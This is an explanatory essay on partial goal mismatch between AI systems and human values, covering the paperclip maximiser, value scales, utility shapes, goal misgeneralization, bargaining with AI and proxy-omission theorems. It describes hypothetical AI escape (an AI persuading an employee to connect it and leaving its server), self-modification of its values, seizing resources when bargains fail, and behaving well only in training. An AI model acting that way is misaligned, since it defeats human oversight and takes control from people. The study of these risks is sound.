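# Partial goal mismatch between AI and humans, and how much of it would be tolerable

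## The claim about a world that is one tenth paperclips

Partial goal mismatch occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) has a goal, or produces results, that only partly match what people value. In the usual illustrations of danger from AI, a machine far more capable than any human takes over the world's resources and uses all of them for something worthless. A partial failure is harder to judge. Suppose that a powerful AI leaves nine tenths of the world as people would want it and turns the other tenth into paperclips. One person might call that a great success with a small flaw, and another might call it a disaster barely better than total failure. Which view is right matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, because no method of alignment is exact and developers need some idea of how much error people could live with. The figure of one tenth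 is only illustrative.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example dates from 2003, and either of two people may have thought of it first. In March of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, mentioned an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. He did not explain the image. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) developed the example that summer in a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would convert first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom must have written the paper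 some time before he presented it, so the dates do not settle who had the idea first.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also meant different things by the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he had another failure in mind, in which people give the AI one goal and its internal processes converge on a different one that looks arbitrary from the outside. Specialists call Bostrom's kind of mistake an outer alignment failure and Yudkowsky's an inner one. The wiki's newer name, which replaces paperclips with molecular squiggles, suits Yudkowsky's version better, since nobody would order an AI to make squiggles. The difference hardly matters for the question of value, because the paperclips stand for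 anything that people would consider almost worthless.

A utility function makes the idea exact by assigning a number to every possible outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. For the paperclip maximiser, the number is the count of paperclips. Human life, learning and joy do not affect it, so the machine could raise the count by turning any matter that sustains them into paperclips. It could therefore destroy humanity without malice. It also would not drop its goal as silly, because it would judge a change of goal by the goal it already has, and the change would mean fewer paperclips.

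Such a machine is a full optimiser, an AI that turns all the resources it can reach to a goal people do not share. A partly mismatched AI might instead have a utility function with one term for human flourishing and another for paperclips, or one that describes flourishing slightly wrongly. Bostrom described a case of this sort in the same 2003 paper, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. The outcome share is the fraction of the world's resources that ends up serving goals people do not share. It is 1 for a successful full optimiser and 0.1 in the standard example.

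One remark in that paper points towards leniency. Bostrom thought that if a superintelligence's benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would give a person a very long and very good life, so the exact distribution might matter less than making sure everybody got something. He was writing about division among people (and perhaps other sentient creatures), but the same arithmetic applies when a tenth of the world goes to paperclips, so nobody living in the other nine tenths need be poor.

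### A scale for the value of futures

“Nearly as bad” means little without a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Gambles over those two outcomes define the values in between. A future is worth 0.9 if it is as good as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since the expected value of that gamble is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If a future is worth less than 0.5, people should give it up for a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, even if it looks pleasant.

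The construction works for any moral view that ranks uncertain prospects in line with the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out. The view must be able to compare any two prospects (completeness), and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C (transitivity). If one prospect lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two must be equally good (continuity). Mixing the same third prospect into two others, in the same proportion, must not change how those two rank (independence). Some reasonable views violate these axioms, most obviously those on which some outcomes can't be compared. Non-consequentialists can also use the scale, because a view can rank every outcome and still deny that one should always bring about the best.

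Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best", or a eutopia, if it is worth at least 0.9, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5. They give these thresholds no special significance. A gain of 0.1 is worth the same anywhere on the scale, whether from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.45 to 0.55, or from 0.9 to 1. Losing the top tenth of the scale for certain is therefore as bad as a one in ten risk of extinction on the way to the best feasible future.

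The full optimiser's world has a value of 0, at least if neither the AI nor its paperclips have any value of their own. The dispute is over the value of the partial world. It is 0.9, exactly the threshold for a near-best future, if value is proportional to the resources in good use and people put their nine tenths to the best possible use. The second condition is easy to overlook. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best futures are a narrow target, and that a rich, free and happy society could fall far short of them through a moral error it never notices. Even a world with no paperclips, fully under human control, might therefore be worth much less than 0.9.

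### Whether a lost tenth is an existential catastrophe

Writers on the long-term future use the term "existential risk" for threats of loss on the scale of extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause the “permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development”. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but he writes that in such a catastrophe “the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains”. The research group Convergence Analysis quotes this passage in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*.

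A loss of one tenth of humanity's potential meets neither definition. Bostrom's four classes of existential risk are extinction, permanent stagnation, a good start that later comes to ruin, and “flawed realization”, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. The last is the nearest match. Permanently losing a tenth to the AI would be irremediable but not dismal, because Bostrom reserves “dismal” for futures that realise only a small part of the value they could have had.

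Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent and puts a number where they have an adjective. On her approach an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In symbols,

$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where E is the expected value beforehand, E_C the expected value given the event, E_X the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain, and α the fraction that counts as large. She suggests that α might be 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. With extinction at 0 and prior hopes at 1, a fall to 0.9 is a loss of 10 per cent, far short of either figure.

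Her formula measures the loss against what people could expect beforehand, not against the best feasible future. If the reasonable expectation before anyone built the AI was 0.45, then an AI that locked in a future worth 0.9 would double it. That would be the opposite of an existential catastrophe. Greaves uses Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term “existential eucatastrophe” for such an event, in which the gain is comparable to the whole expected value of the future as it stood. So the same world can be a serious loss compared with what was achievable and still be much better than what was likely. Much of the disagreement about partial mismatch may come from people making different comparisons.

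A loss can fall outside the definition and still be very large. Bostrom estimates, on cautious assumptions that leave out space settlement and digital minds, that the earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. A tenth of that is 10¹⁵, more than a hundred thousand times the present population. His rule of thumb for altruists, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an “OK outcome”, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken alone, this rule gives no reason to prefer the whole future to nine tenths of it. But he also points out that the losses from any persistent inefficiency would add up to a very large total over so long a future. Convergence Analysis classes such cases as “non-existential trajectory changes” and warns that “non-existential” does not mean unimportant.

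All this assumes that only a tenth of the value is lost. If losing a tenth of the resources, or a small error in the goal, could destroy most of the value, the definitions would apply after all.

### Two strengths of the claim, and four premises

The strong form of the claim is that the partial world is as bad as the total loss, or nearly so, with a value close to 0 even though nine tenths of it is not paperclips. This is a demanding belief, because anyone who values the partial world at 0.05 must be willing to give up a guarantee of it for a 6 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 94 per cent chance of extinction. The weak form is that the partial world is much better than the paperclip maximiser's but still unacceptable, either because the loss is too large to tolerate while anyone could still reduce it, or because nobody has the right to impose it on others.

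The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a statement close to the strong form. Under *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they answer no, but say that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic and that mostly aligned AIs need not yield mostly okay outcomes. Since this claim is about AIs rather than worlds, one can accept it and still think that a world which really was nine tenths good would be splendid. Four premises could support the paperclip claim in one form or the other.

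The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry says that seemingly small deviations from human values could lose most of the value. Another page of the book's supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes a superintelligence that has almost all human values but lacks a preference for novelty, so its future might not be good. If small errors in a goal do cause such large losses, the one-tenth world is unlikely, because an AI whose goal was slightly off would produce something much worse. How far this premise holds depends on the kind of error, especially whether the AI pursues a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that alignment need not be perfect and that a designer who knew exactly what they were doing could build in some tolerance for error.

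Another objection is that a partial loss would not stay partial. Bostrom notes that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources ultimately open to it, so the late division of resources matters most. If paperclip production started with a tenth of all resources and grew just 1 per cent a year faster than everything else, it would hold nine tenths after about 440 years. An AI might also share the world only while people could force it to. This objection, too, is to the figure of one tenth, and a guarantee that the share would stay fixed would answer it.

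The share of value lost can be larger or smaller than the share of the world lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that doing badly on one drags down the whole. In their toy model, with five factors that each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, while the best feasible one (here the 99.9th percentile) scores about 0.48. Even five factors at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.59. This supports the strong claim when the missing tenth is a kind of good, such as autonomy. It gives much less support when the missing tenth is matter, because people with nine tenths of the galaxies could still be happy, free and diverse, and only the factor for size would drop. The loss of value can also be smaller than a tenth, since on the theories that Moorhouse and MacAskill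 call easygoing, as opposed to fussy, many different futures come close to the best.

How wrong an act is does not always depend on how much of the world it affects. If the AI cleared its tenth by killing the people who lived there, the killing would matter more than the size of the tenth. Bostrom, arguing from clear cases to unclear ones, starts from the judgement that a small genocide is wrong, which people make without working out what fraction of humanity the victims were. This premise gives little support to the strong claim, since a world with a terrible crime in it may still be far better than an empty one. But it supports the weak claim well, since a moral view can value a future at 0.9 and still forbid anyone to bring it about.

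## Three things that "ten per cent" can measure

A person who calls an AI "ninety per cent aligned" might be talking about its results, its goal or its behaviour. The outcome share, 0.1 in the standard example, measures only the results. If the AI's utility function multiplies paperclips by 0.1 and human ends by 0.9, the goal weight of paperclips is 0.1. If the AI acts as people would in nine tested cases out of ten, its agreement rate is 90 per cent. None of these three figures determines the others, so a goal that is one tenth wrong need not lead to a world that is one tenth wrong or to bad behaviour one time in ten.

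### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose that an AI has one unit of resources to divide between human ends, which get h, and paperclips, which get p, so that h + p = 1. Its goal is to maximise

$$U = 0.9h + 0.1p.$$

Suppose an AI's goal gives a weight of 0.9 to resources for people and 0.1 to resources for paperclips. It will give people all the resources, not nine tenths of them. Moving a hundredth of the resources from people to paperclips loses 0.009 and gains 0.001, however the resources are divided, so the AI never makes a paperclip. Paperclips therefore have a goal weight of 0.1 but an outcome share of 0.

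That calculation assumes that a unit of resources makes one unit of paperclip value. If it makes 20 instead, the goal becomes 0.9h + 0.1 × 20p, or 0.9h + 2p. Moving resources from people to paperclips now always raises the total, so people get nothing, although the weight on paperclips is still 0.1. The AI switches from favouring people to favouring paperclips at 9 units of paperclip value per unit of resources. At exactly that rate it is indifferent between all divisions, so it could leave a world that is one tenth paperclips, but only by accident.

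Even the weight depends on the choice of units. A weight of 0.1 per thousand paperclips describes the same goal as a weight of 0.0001 per paperclip. So "paperclips have a weight of ten per cent" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen a unit for each good and worked out how many units the available resources could make.

Both of these goals are linear, so the millionth paperclip counts for as much as the first. With a logarithm there are diminishing returns, because each doubling of a quantity adds the same amount. Let the goal be

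$$U = 0.9\ln h + 0.1\ln p.$$

Moving a little from people to paperclips now loses 0.9/h per unit moved and gains 0.1/p. The AI stops where the two are equal, at h = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so people get nine tenths of the resources. This split stays the same however much paperclip value a unit of resources makes. If it makes 20 units, the second term becomes 0.1 ln(20p), which equals 0.1 ln 20 + 0.1 ln p, and the constant 0.1 ln 20 doesn't affect which division is best. The AI gets twenty times as many paperclips from the same tenth. Economists call these Cobb–Douglas preferences. A shopper who has them spends a fixed fraction of income on each good, whatever the prices.

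A satiable goal, one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully, works differently. Let c be the amount of paperclip value the AI makes, and suppose that each unit of c is worth 2 up to a quota of 0.1 and nothing after that. The AI makes its quota and gives people the rest of the resources. People therefore get more when paperclips take fewer resources to make.

| Goal | Paperclips' share if one unit of resources makes 1 unit of c | Paperclips' share if it makes 20 |
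|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.9h + 0.1c | 0 | 100% |
| Square root: 0.9√h + 0.1√c | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| Logarithmic: 0.9 ln h + 0.1 ln c | 10% | 10% |
| Quota: 0.9h + 2 × (c or 0.1, whichever is smaller) | 10% | 0.5% |

Only the logarithmic goal reliably turns a weight of one tenth into a share of one tenth. The square-root goal also has diminishing returns, but they are weaker, and it gives a tenth only if a unit of resources makes 9 units of paperclip value. The quota gives a tenth only if it is the right size. So a small weight on paperclips is neither necessary nor sufficient for a one-tenth world. A single AI that is free to divide everything will leave such a world if its returns on both goals diminish at about the right rate, or if the number of paperclips it wants has a suitable limit.

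### Whether a quota would hold

Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the quota goal, though it looks like the safest of the four. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their book, they point out that an agent with both a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable overall. A person soon has enough oxygen but goes on wanting to improve the world. They expect an AI to have many messy preferences, and think a single one without a limit would be enough to make it take all the remaining resources.

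Their arithmetic is right, but how people fare depends on which preference has no ceiling. In the quota goal above, the human preference has none, so people receive everything left over. If the two terms were swapped, people would get a small reserve and the rest would go to paperclips. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives a simplified example of the bad case, in which 90 per cent of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious and misaligned. Satisfying the 90 per cent leaves an AI that acts almost as if it were wholly misaligned.

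A second difficulty is that the AI can never be quite sure it has met its quota. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Once it seems to have ten, it still does better by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping, so it keeps absorbing resources. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI whose only aim is to paint one car red. The AI could always add another check or build defences against anyone with blue paint.

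Unlike those two agents, the AI with the quota goal has another use for the resources. It values meeting its full quota at 0.2 and leaving a hundredth of the resources to humans at 0.009, so it will use that hundredth for checking only if the checks raise its confidence that it has met the quota by more than 4.5 percentage points. Once it is 96 per cent sure, no check can raise its confidence that much. It stops because it values people, and an AI that had only the paperclip quota would have no reason to leave anyone the remainder.

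Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that such restraint would last. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI to do just enough would produce a superficial patch, which would fail as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. For instance, a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a hard-working one. They base this prediction on their judgement that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, then stop". Their argument is a reason to doubt that developers could obtain a quota goal, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of that goal.

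### A paperclipper that also likes people

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, imagined a mixed goal in a system that nobody designed around a formula. In his story, the Acme paperclip company completes an AI to run its factory in August 2031. The AI persuades an employee to connect it to the internet through a phone, disappears from its server, and soon starts turning the moon into paperclips, but it leaves the earth as it was. The engineers explain that they had also trained it to enjoy dealing with people and doing what they want. Herd asks whether the AI will stay friendly and make a paradise on earth while it converts most of the galaxy.

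If it did, people would live happily on less than a trillionth of the galaxy's matter, and the outcome share would be almost 1. Yet anyone who judged the AI by how it treated the people around it might put its agreement rate close to 100 per cent.

Herd was mainly interested in whether the mixture would last. His AI learns from reward and, instead of a written utility function, has a critic network that estimates how good each plan is. It has learned how to retrain that critic and could delete its own liking for people. This plan scores slightly higher for paperclips, because the AI would no longer spend effort on people, but much lower for helping them. Herd thought the result would depend on details such as how the system samples possible futures and adds up its estimates.

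One reader replied that an agent that correctly foresaw the effects would never make the change, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would not drop its goal. This is true of the exact maximisers in the table. Deleting the human term would only be an indirect way of moving resources to paperclips, and each of those AIs has already moved as many as is best under its present goal. Herd answered that the critic does not score states of the world directly, so the whole system need not behave like a maximiser. He wanted to ask whether it would become one after gaining the power to edit itself.

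Another reader objected that the story assumes the hardest part, which is getting the AI to learn what people want. Specifying that takes a great deal of information, the reader argued, and an AI that had all of it would need only a little more to be fully aligned. Herd agreed that his fable depends mostly on this assumption. The same objection applies to the four formulas, in which h stands for exactly what people value and the goal's only fault is that something else competes with h.

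### Some human values, or all of them at a low weight

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong kind of fault to expect. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them.

Full loading at a low weight can turn out very well when the other goal can be fully satisfied, because the low weight matters only until then. If the weight on people in the quota goal is cut from 0.9 to 0.001, the AI still makes its 0.1 units of paperclip value first, then gives people everything that remains. If one unit of resources makes one unit of paperclip value, people get nine tenths of the resources, just as before.

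Partial loading replaces h with something else. An AI might have one drive that resembles curiosity and another that resembles conservation, so people might well call it humane. Given enough power, it might pursue its curiosity with unconscious machinery and preserve a version of humanity edited to suit it better. The term that observers label "human values" could have a weight of 0.9, or even 1, and the resources the AI spent on it could still produce little that people want. Increasing the weight would only produce more of the wrong thing.

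The distinction is sound, and it limits what the resource example can show. Nine tenths of the resources counts as nine tenths for people only if the human term is right, or if people decide how to use what they receive. The distinction does not settle how much people would lose if the human term were incomplete, which depends on what is missing and how hard the AI optimises.

### Acting nicely 95 per cent of the time

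Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is probably 95 per cent nice and will therefore leave humanity a respectable part of the universe. They argue that many different goals lead to humane behaviour in the situations an AI meets during training, where it has few options. A superintelligence would have far more options, and people would flourish only if flourishing people were part of the outcome it liked best among all those it could reach. An AI could behave humanely in training even if its preferred outcome did not include flourishing people.

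An AI's agreement rate on a test can reveal little about its goal. Suppose that developers test a pure paperclip maximiser on 100 cases in a factory, and that in 95 of them kindness to customers is also the best way to sell paperclips. The AI's agreement rate is 95 per cent, although its goal gives people no weight. Now take the first linear goal, 0.9h + 0.1p, and offer the AI a choice between adding 0.01 to h and adding 0.2 to p. It picks the paperclips, since 0.02 is more than 0.009, while people would pick the other option. If every case in a test were like this, the AI's agreement rate would be zero, even though it gives people everything in the division above.

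Researchers have found mismatches of this kind in trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations, in which agents trained by reward kept their skills in unfamiliar conditions but used them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any kind of machine learning. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in the test setting, it can still achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits another goal that was also consistent with training. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. In the extreme case, a model could behave as its designers intended throughout training and then pursue a different goal whenever the two goals required different behaviour.

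Good behaviour can still be evidence of a good goal. If an AI behaves well when being kind means giving up something it appears to want, that is evidence against many bad goals it might have. The factory test fails mainly because 95 of its cases require no such sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that 95 per cent nice behaviour does not imply a 95 per cent nice goal, but they have not shown that an AI that behaves well probably has a bad goal. That would take a further argument about which goals training tends to produce.

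### Weights in language models

One can also try to measure the weights directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs of written outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and fitted a utility to each outcome. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X,$$

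where N is the quantity of good X, and a_X and b_X are constants for that good. The fit was often very good. From the curves they calculated exchange rates, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The logarithmic fit suggests stable shares, because an AI that maximised a sum of such curves would give each good resources in proportion to its a_X, however many resources each unit required. But the researchers fitted each good separately, which does not show that the utilities of different goods add up in this way, and the models were choosing between sentences and had no resources to divide. A logarithmic curve also implies that the exchange rate between goods generally changes with their quantities, so "ten for one" is not a goal weight in the sense of the linear formula.

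Mazeika and colleagues also measured an agreement rate. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The remaining disagreement, 9.4 per cent, is close to a tenth, but this doesn't imply that the model would keep a tenth of the world for itself. When the model answered open-ended questions after this training, it chose the option with the highest measured utility only 30 per cent of the time, so even its measured utilities predicted its behaviour only loosely.

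The measured weights also vary with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models similar choices in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed a good deal. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none of them with a news article, a Reddit post or no task.

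How much a factor of 2.47 matters depends on the shape of the goal. If a unit of resources makes 5 units of paperclip value, an AI with the linear goal maximises 0.9h + 0.5p and gives people everything. Multiplying the paperclip term by 2.47 makes it about 1.24p, so people get nothing. With the logarithmic goal, the same change would raise the paperclips' share only from 10 to about 22 per cent. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether the models' preferences change with context or only their guesses about what the user expects. Either way, a weight measured in one setting is a poor basis for predicting how an AI would divide resources in another.

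### Shares that the goal does not determine

An AI's goal determines the outcome share only if the AI is free to divide everything. In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines an AI without that freedom. A person gives the AI a utility function and sends it to the right half of the universe, while people stay in the left half. Neither side can affect or observe the other until the end of time, and for both, the value of the universe is the sum of the values of its halves. An AI that considers only what its actions cause then has no reason to kill people or seek power over them, because nothing it does can change the left half.

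If that AI is a full optimiser, the outcome share is one half. If the boundary is moved so that the AI has only a tenth, the result is the standard one-tenth world, even though the AI's goal gives people no weight. Turner uses the story to show that the danger from a power-seeking AI depends partly on its surroundings. He does not offer it as a proposal, and the boundary is magical. Alignment is as hard as ever in his world, and he expects that most mistakes in the AI's goal would leave the right half worthless.

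Some readers doubted that the stakes were lower. One argued that someone who cares a great deal about the right half still loses a great deal if it goes to waste. Turner replied that an AI confined to the right half can't destroy the civilisation in the left, but granted that it could still do harm in its own half by simulating people and torturing them. A boundary therefore limits how much the AI controls, but the AI could still make its part worse than if it were empty.

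In practice, a division would have to come from several agents with different goals sharing control. Suppose one agent cares only about people and another cares only about paperclips. Neither gives any weight to the other's goal, but they might still agree to give nine tenths of the resources to people and one tenth to paperclips. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' utilities. *The Geometric Expectation* notes that one can rewrite this as a sum of logarithms, which allows for parties of unequal weight. If both agents value resources linearly, get nothing without a deal, and bargain with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.9 ln h + 0.1 ln p. This is the same formula as the logarithmic goal, but here it describes a bargain between two agents with linear goals.

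Compromise can be better for both sides than fighting for everything. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight, each side has an expected value of 50. If they agree on methods that reduce suffering with the least disturbance to nature, each gets 60 for certain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how humanity might reach a mostly great future, treats trade between groups with partly different values as the most likely way to reach one. People and a paperclipper have less to offer each other. If both want the same matter and value it linearly, a certain tenth is worth as much to the paperclipper as a one in ten chance of everything, and the only gain from a deal is avoiding the losses from a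 fight.

Such a bargain lasts only while the AI prefers its share to the chance of taking more. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI whose utility rises linearly with resources and which has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe. It will cooperate only if people offer it more than half. By the same reasoning, if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it will accept a tenth only while it thinks its chance of success is below 10 per cent. Forethought suggests that companies train AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, so that smaller offers are enough. An AI whose utility was the square root of its share would accept a tenth until its chance of success passed about 32 per cent.

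## Goals that leave out something people value

The divisions of resources above assume that the human part of the AI's goal is right. Suppose instead that the AI spends nothing on paperclips and works only for people, but with a subset proxy, a goal that leaves out at least one thing they value. People may still lose a little of the future's value or nearly all of it.

### A future that lacks only novelty

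In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single human value could mean losing everything of value. He imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

The repetition follows from how a maximiser ranks its options. Suppose the best experience scores 100 and the next best 99. People get bored, so for them the hundredth replay of the best experience is worth much less than 99. A mind without boredom still scores that replay at 100, so it never chooses the second-best experience. As with the linear goals above, a tiny difference in score means the top option gets everything.

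Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. Exploring helps an agent find good options, but once it has found them, an efficient agent spends most of its time on the best one so far. He considers the human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake a quirk of evolution, and he sees no reason for other minds to share it.

Yudkowsky describes two more goals that leave out something people value. A mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another mind might value everything people value except subjective experience, and go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second kind of mind is possible.

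The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* includes a popular analogy for how a nearly correct description can be useless, which is that dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the friend. But every digit of a phone number is essential, and every human value may not be. A cake missing one of its ten ingredients may be perfectly edible, depending on which one is missing. Yudkowsky makes the more careful claim that there is more than one value whose loss alone would destroy all value, though this is not true of every value. Even that claim rests on a judgement about the cases. A hedonist who cared only about the total amount of pleasure might rank a future that endlessly replays one experience close to the best possible.

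### Why the missing goods fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of such omissions. It describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, each of which represents something people value. The value of a state, U(s), rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI's goal depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The AI starts from some initial state and changes the world bit by bit until it scores as high on that goal as it can.

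They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the goal omits is at its floor there. Suppose one of those attributes were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would leave the AI's score unchanged, because the goal ignores it, and would free some resources, because cost rises with every attribute. The AI could then raise its score by using those resources to increase an attribute its goal does include, so it would not have settled on that state.

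This argument doesn't depend on how much people care about the omitted attribute. In Yudkowsky's endless replay, the omitted attribute is novelty. Any departure from the best experience would lower the mind's score, so it repeats that experience forever. The argument also applies to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal omits everything people value. As the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) notes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the theorem requires the AI's goal to rise with the attributes it includes, but it doesn't require people to value those attributes.

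The theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) depends heavily on its assumption about resource use. One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained that a casual reader could miss how much the strict-increase assumptions mattered. In the model, an omitted good only uses up resources and never helps produce anything the AI wants, but real goods often do help. An AI that cared only about a factory's output would keep the workers healthy for as long as healthy workers produced more. It would do nothing for their health beyond that point, and once machines could do the work more cheaply, the theorem would apply in full.

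Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result is unsurprising and that the final state may not be bad. How good it is depends on how low the floors are and how much the remaining goods are worth without the missing ones.

### Four goods and a fixed budget

Their worked example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. Call the amounts a, b, c and d. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100:

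$$U = a + b + c + d, \qquad a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \le 100.$$

Because of the squares, each further unit of a good uses more of the budget than the last, so the best plan is to spread the budget evenly. Each good is then at 5, and the total is 20.

Well-being is hard to measure, so suppose the designers give the AI a goal that includes only revenue and engagement quality. If the floors are at zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the AI splits the budget between the other two goods. Each reaches √50, or about 7.07, for a total of about 14.1. This is still 71 per cent of the best total for all four goods, because the AI spends the freed resources on things people also value.

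People who watched the site early on might have thought the AI was doing well. Suppose diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and revenue and quality at 3 each, for a total of 18. As the AI moves resources from the first pair to the second, the total can rise to 20, with all four goods at 5, before falling towards 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation of the website has the same rise, plateau and fall.

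The size of the loss depends on the floors. If something outside the AI's control, such as a law, kept diversity and well-being from falling below 3, the total would end at 18.8. With floors of 1 it would end at 16, and with floors of 0 at 14.1. The example doesn't work for floors below zero, because the square of −3 is 9, the same as the square of 3. Pushing well-being from zero to −3 would use budget instead of freeing it, so the AI would leave it at zero however low the floor was. Modeling lower floors requires a formula in which an attribute's budget use keeps falling as the attribute falls.

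### When the floor is far down

Neth has such an example, with only two goods. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, let value be x + y, and let the possible states be those with

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0.$$

Suppose people value the total of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the two are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ = 20. The total is highest when x and y are equal. Then 2ˣ = 10, so each is about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. An AI whose goal includes only happiness drives beauty to its minimum of zero. That leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness reaches about 4.25, which is now the whole total and 64 per cent of the best one.

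If the floor on beauty is lowered to −10, so that the world can become extremely ugly, the AI takes beauty all the way down, and the total ends at about −5.7. Giving up those ten further units of beauty raises happiness by only 0.07. Happiness can never exceed log₂ 20, about 4.32, however much beauty the AI gives up, so the total can fall without limit as the floor is lowered.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 identifies exactly when this can happen. For any level of value u, take the set of states that are affordable and worth at least u:

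$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}.$$

Their condition is that this set is compact for every u, meaning it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps pushing the world one way must eventually run out of resources or drop below u. If the condition holds, then for every subset proxy, every omitted attribute and every level u, however low, there is some floor for that attribute low enough that the AI is bound to end with a value of u or less. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee.

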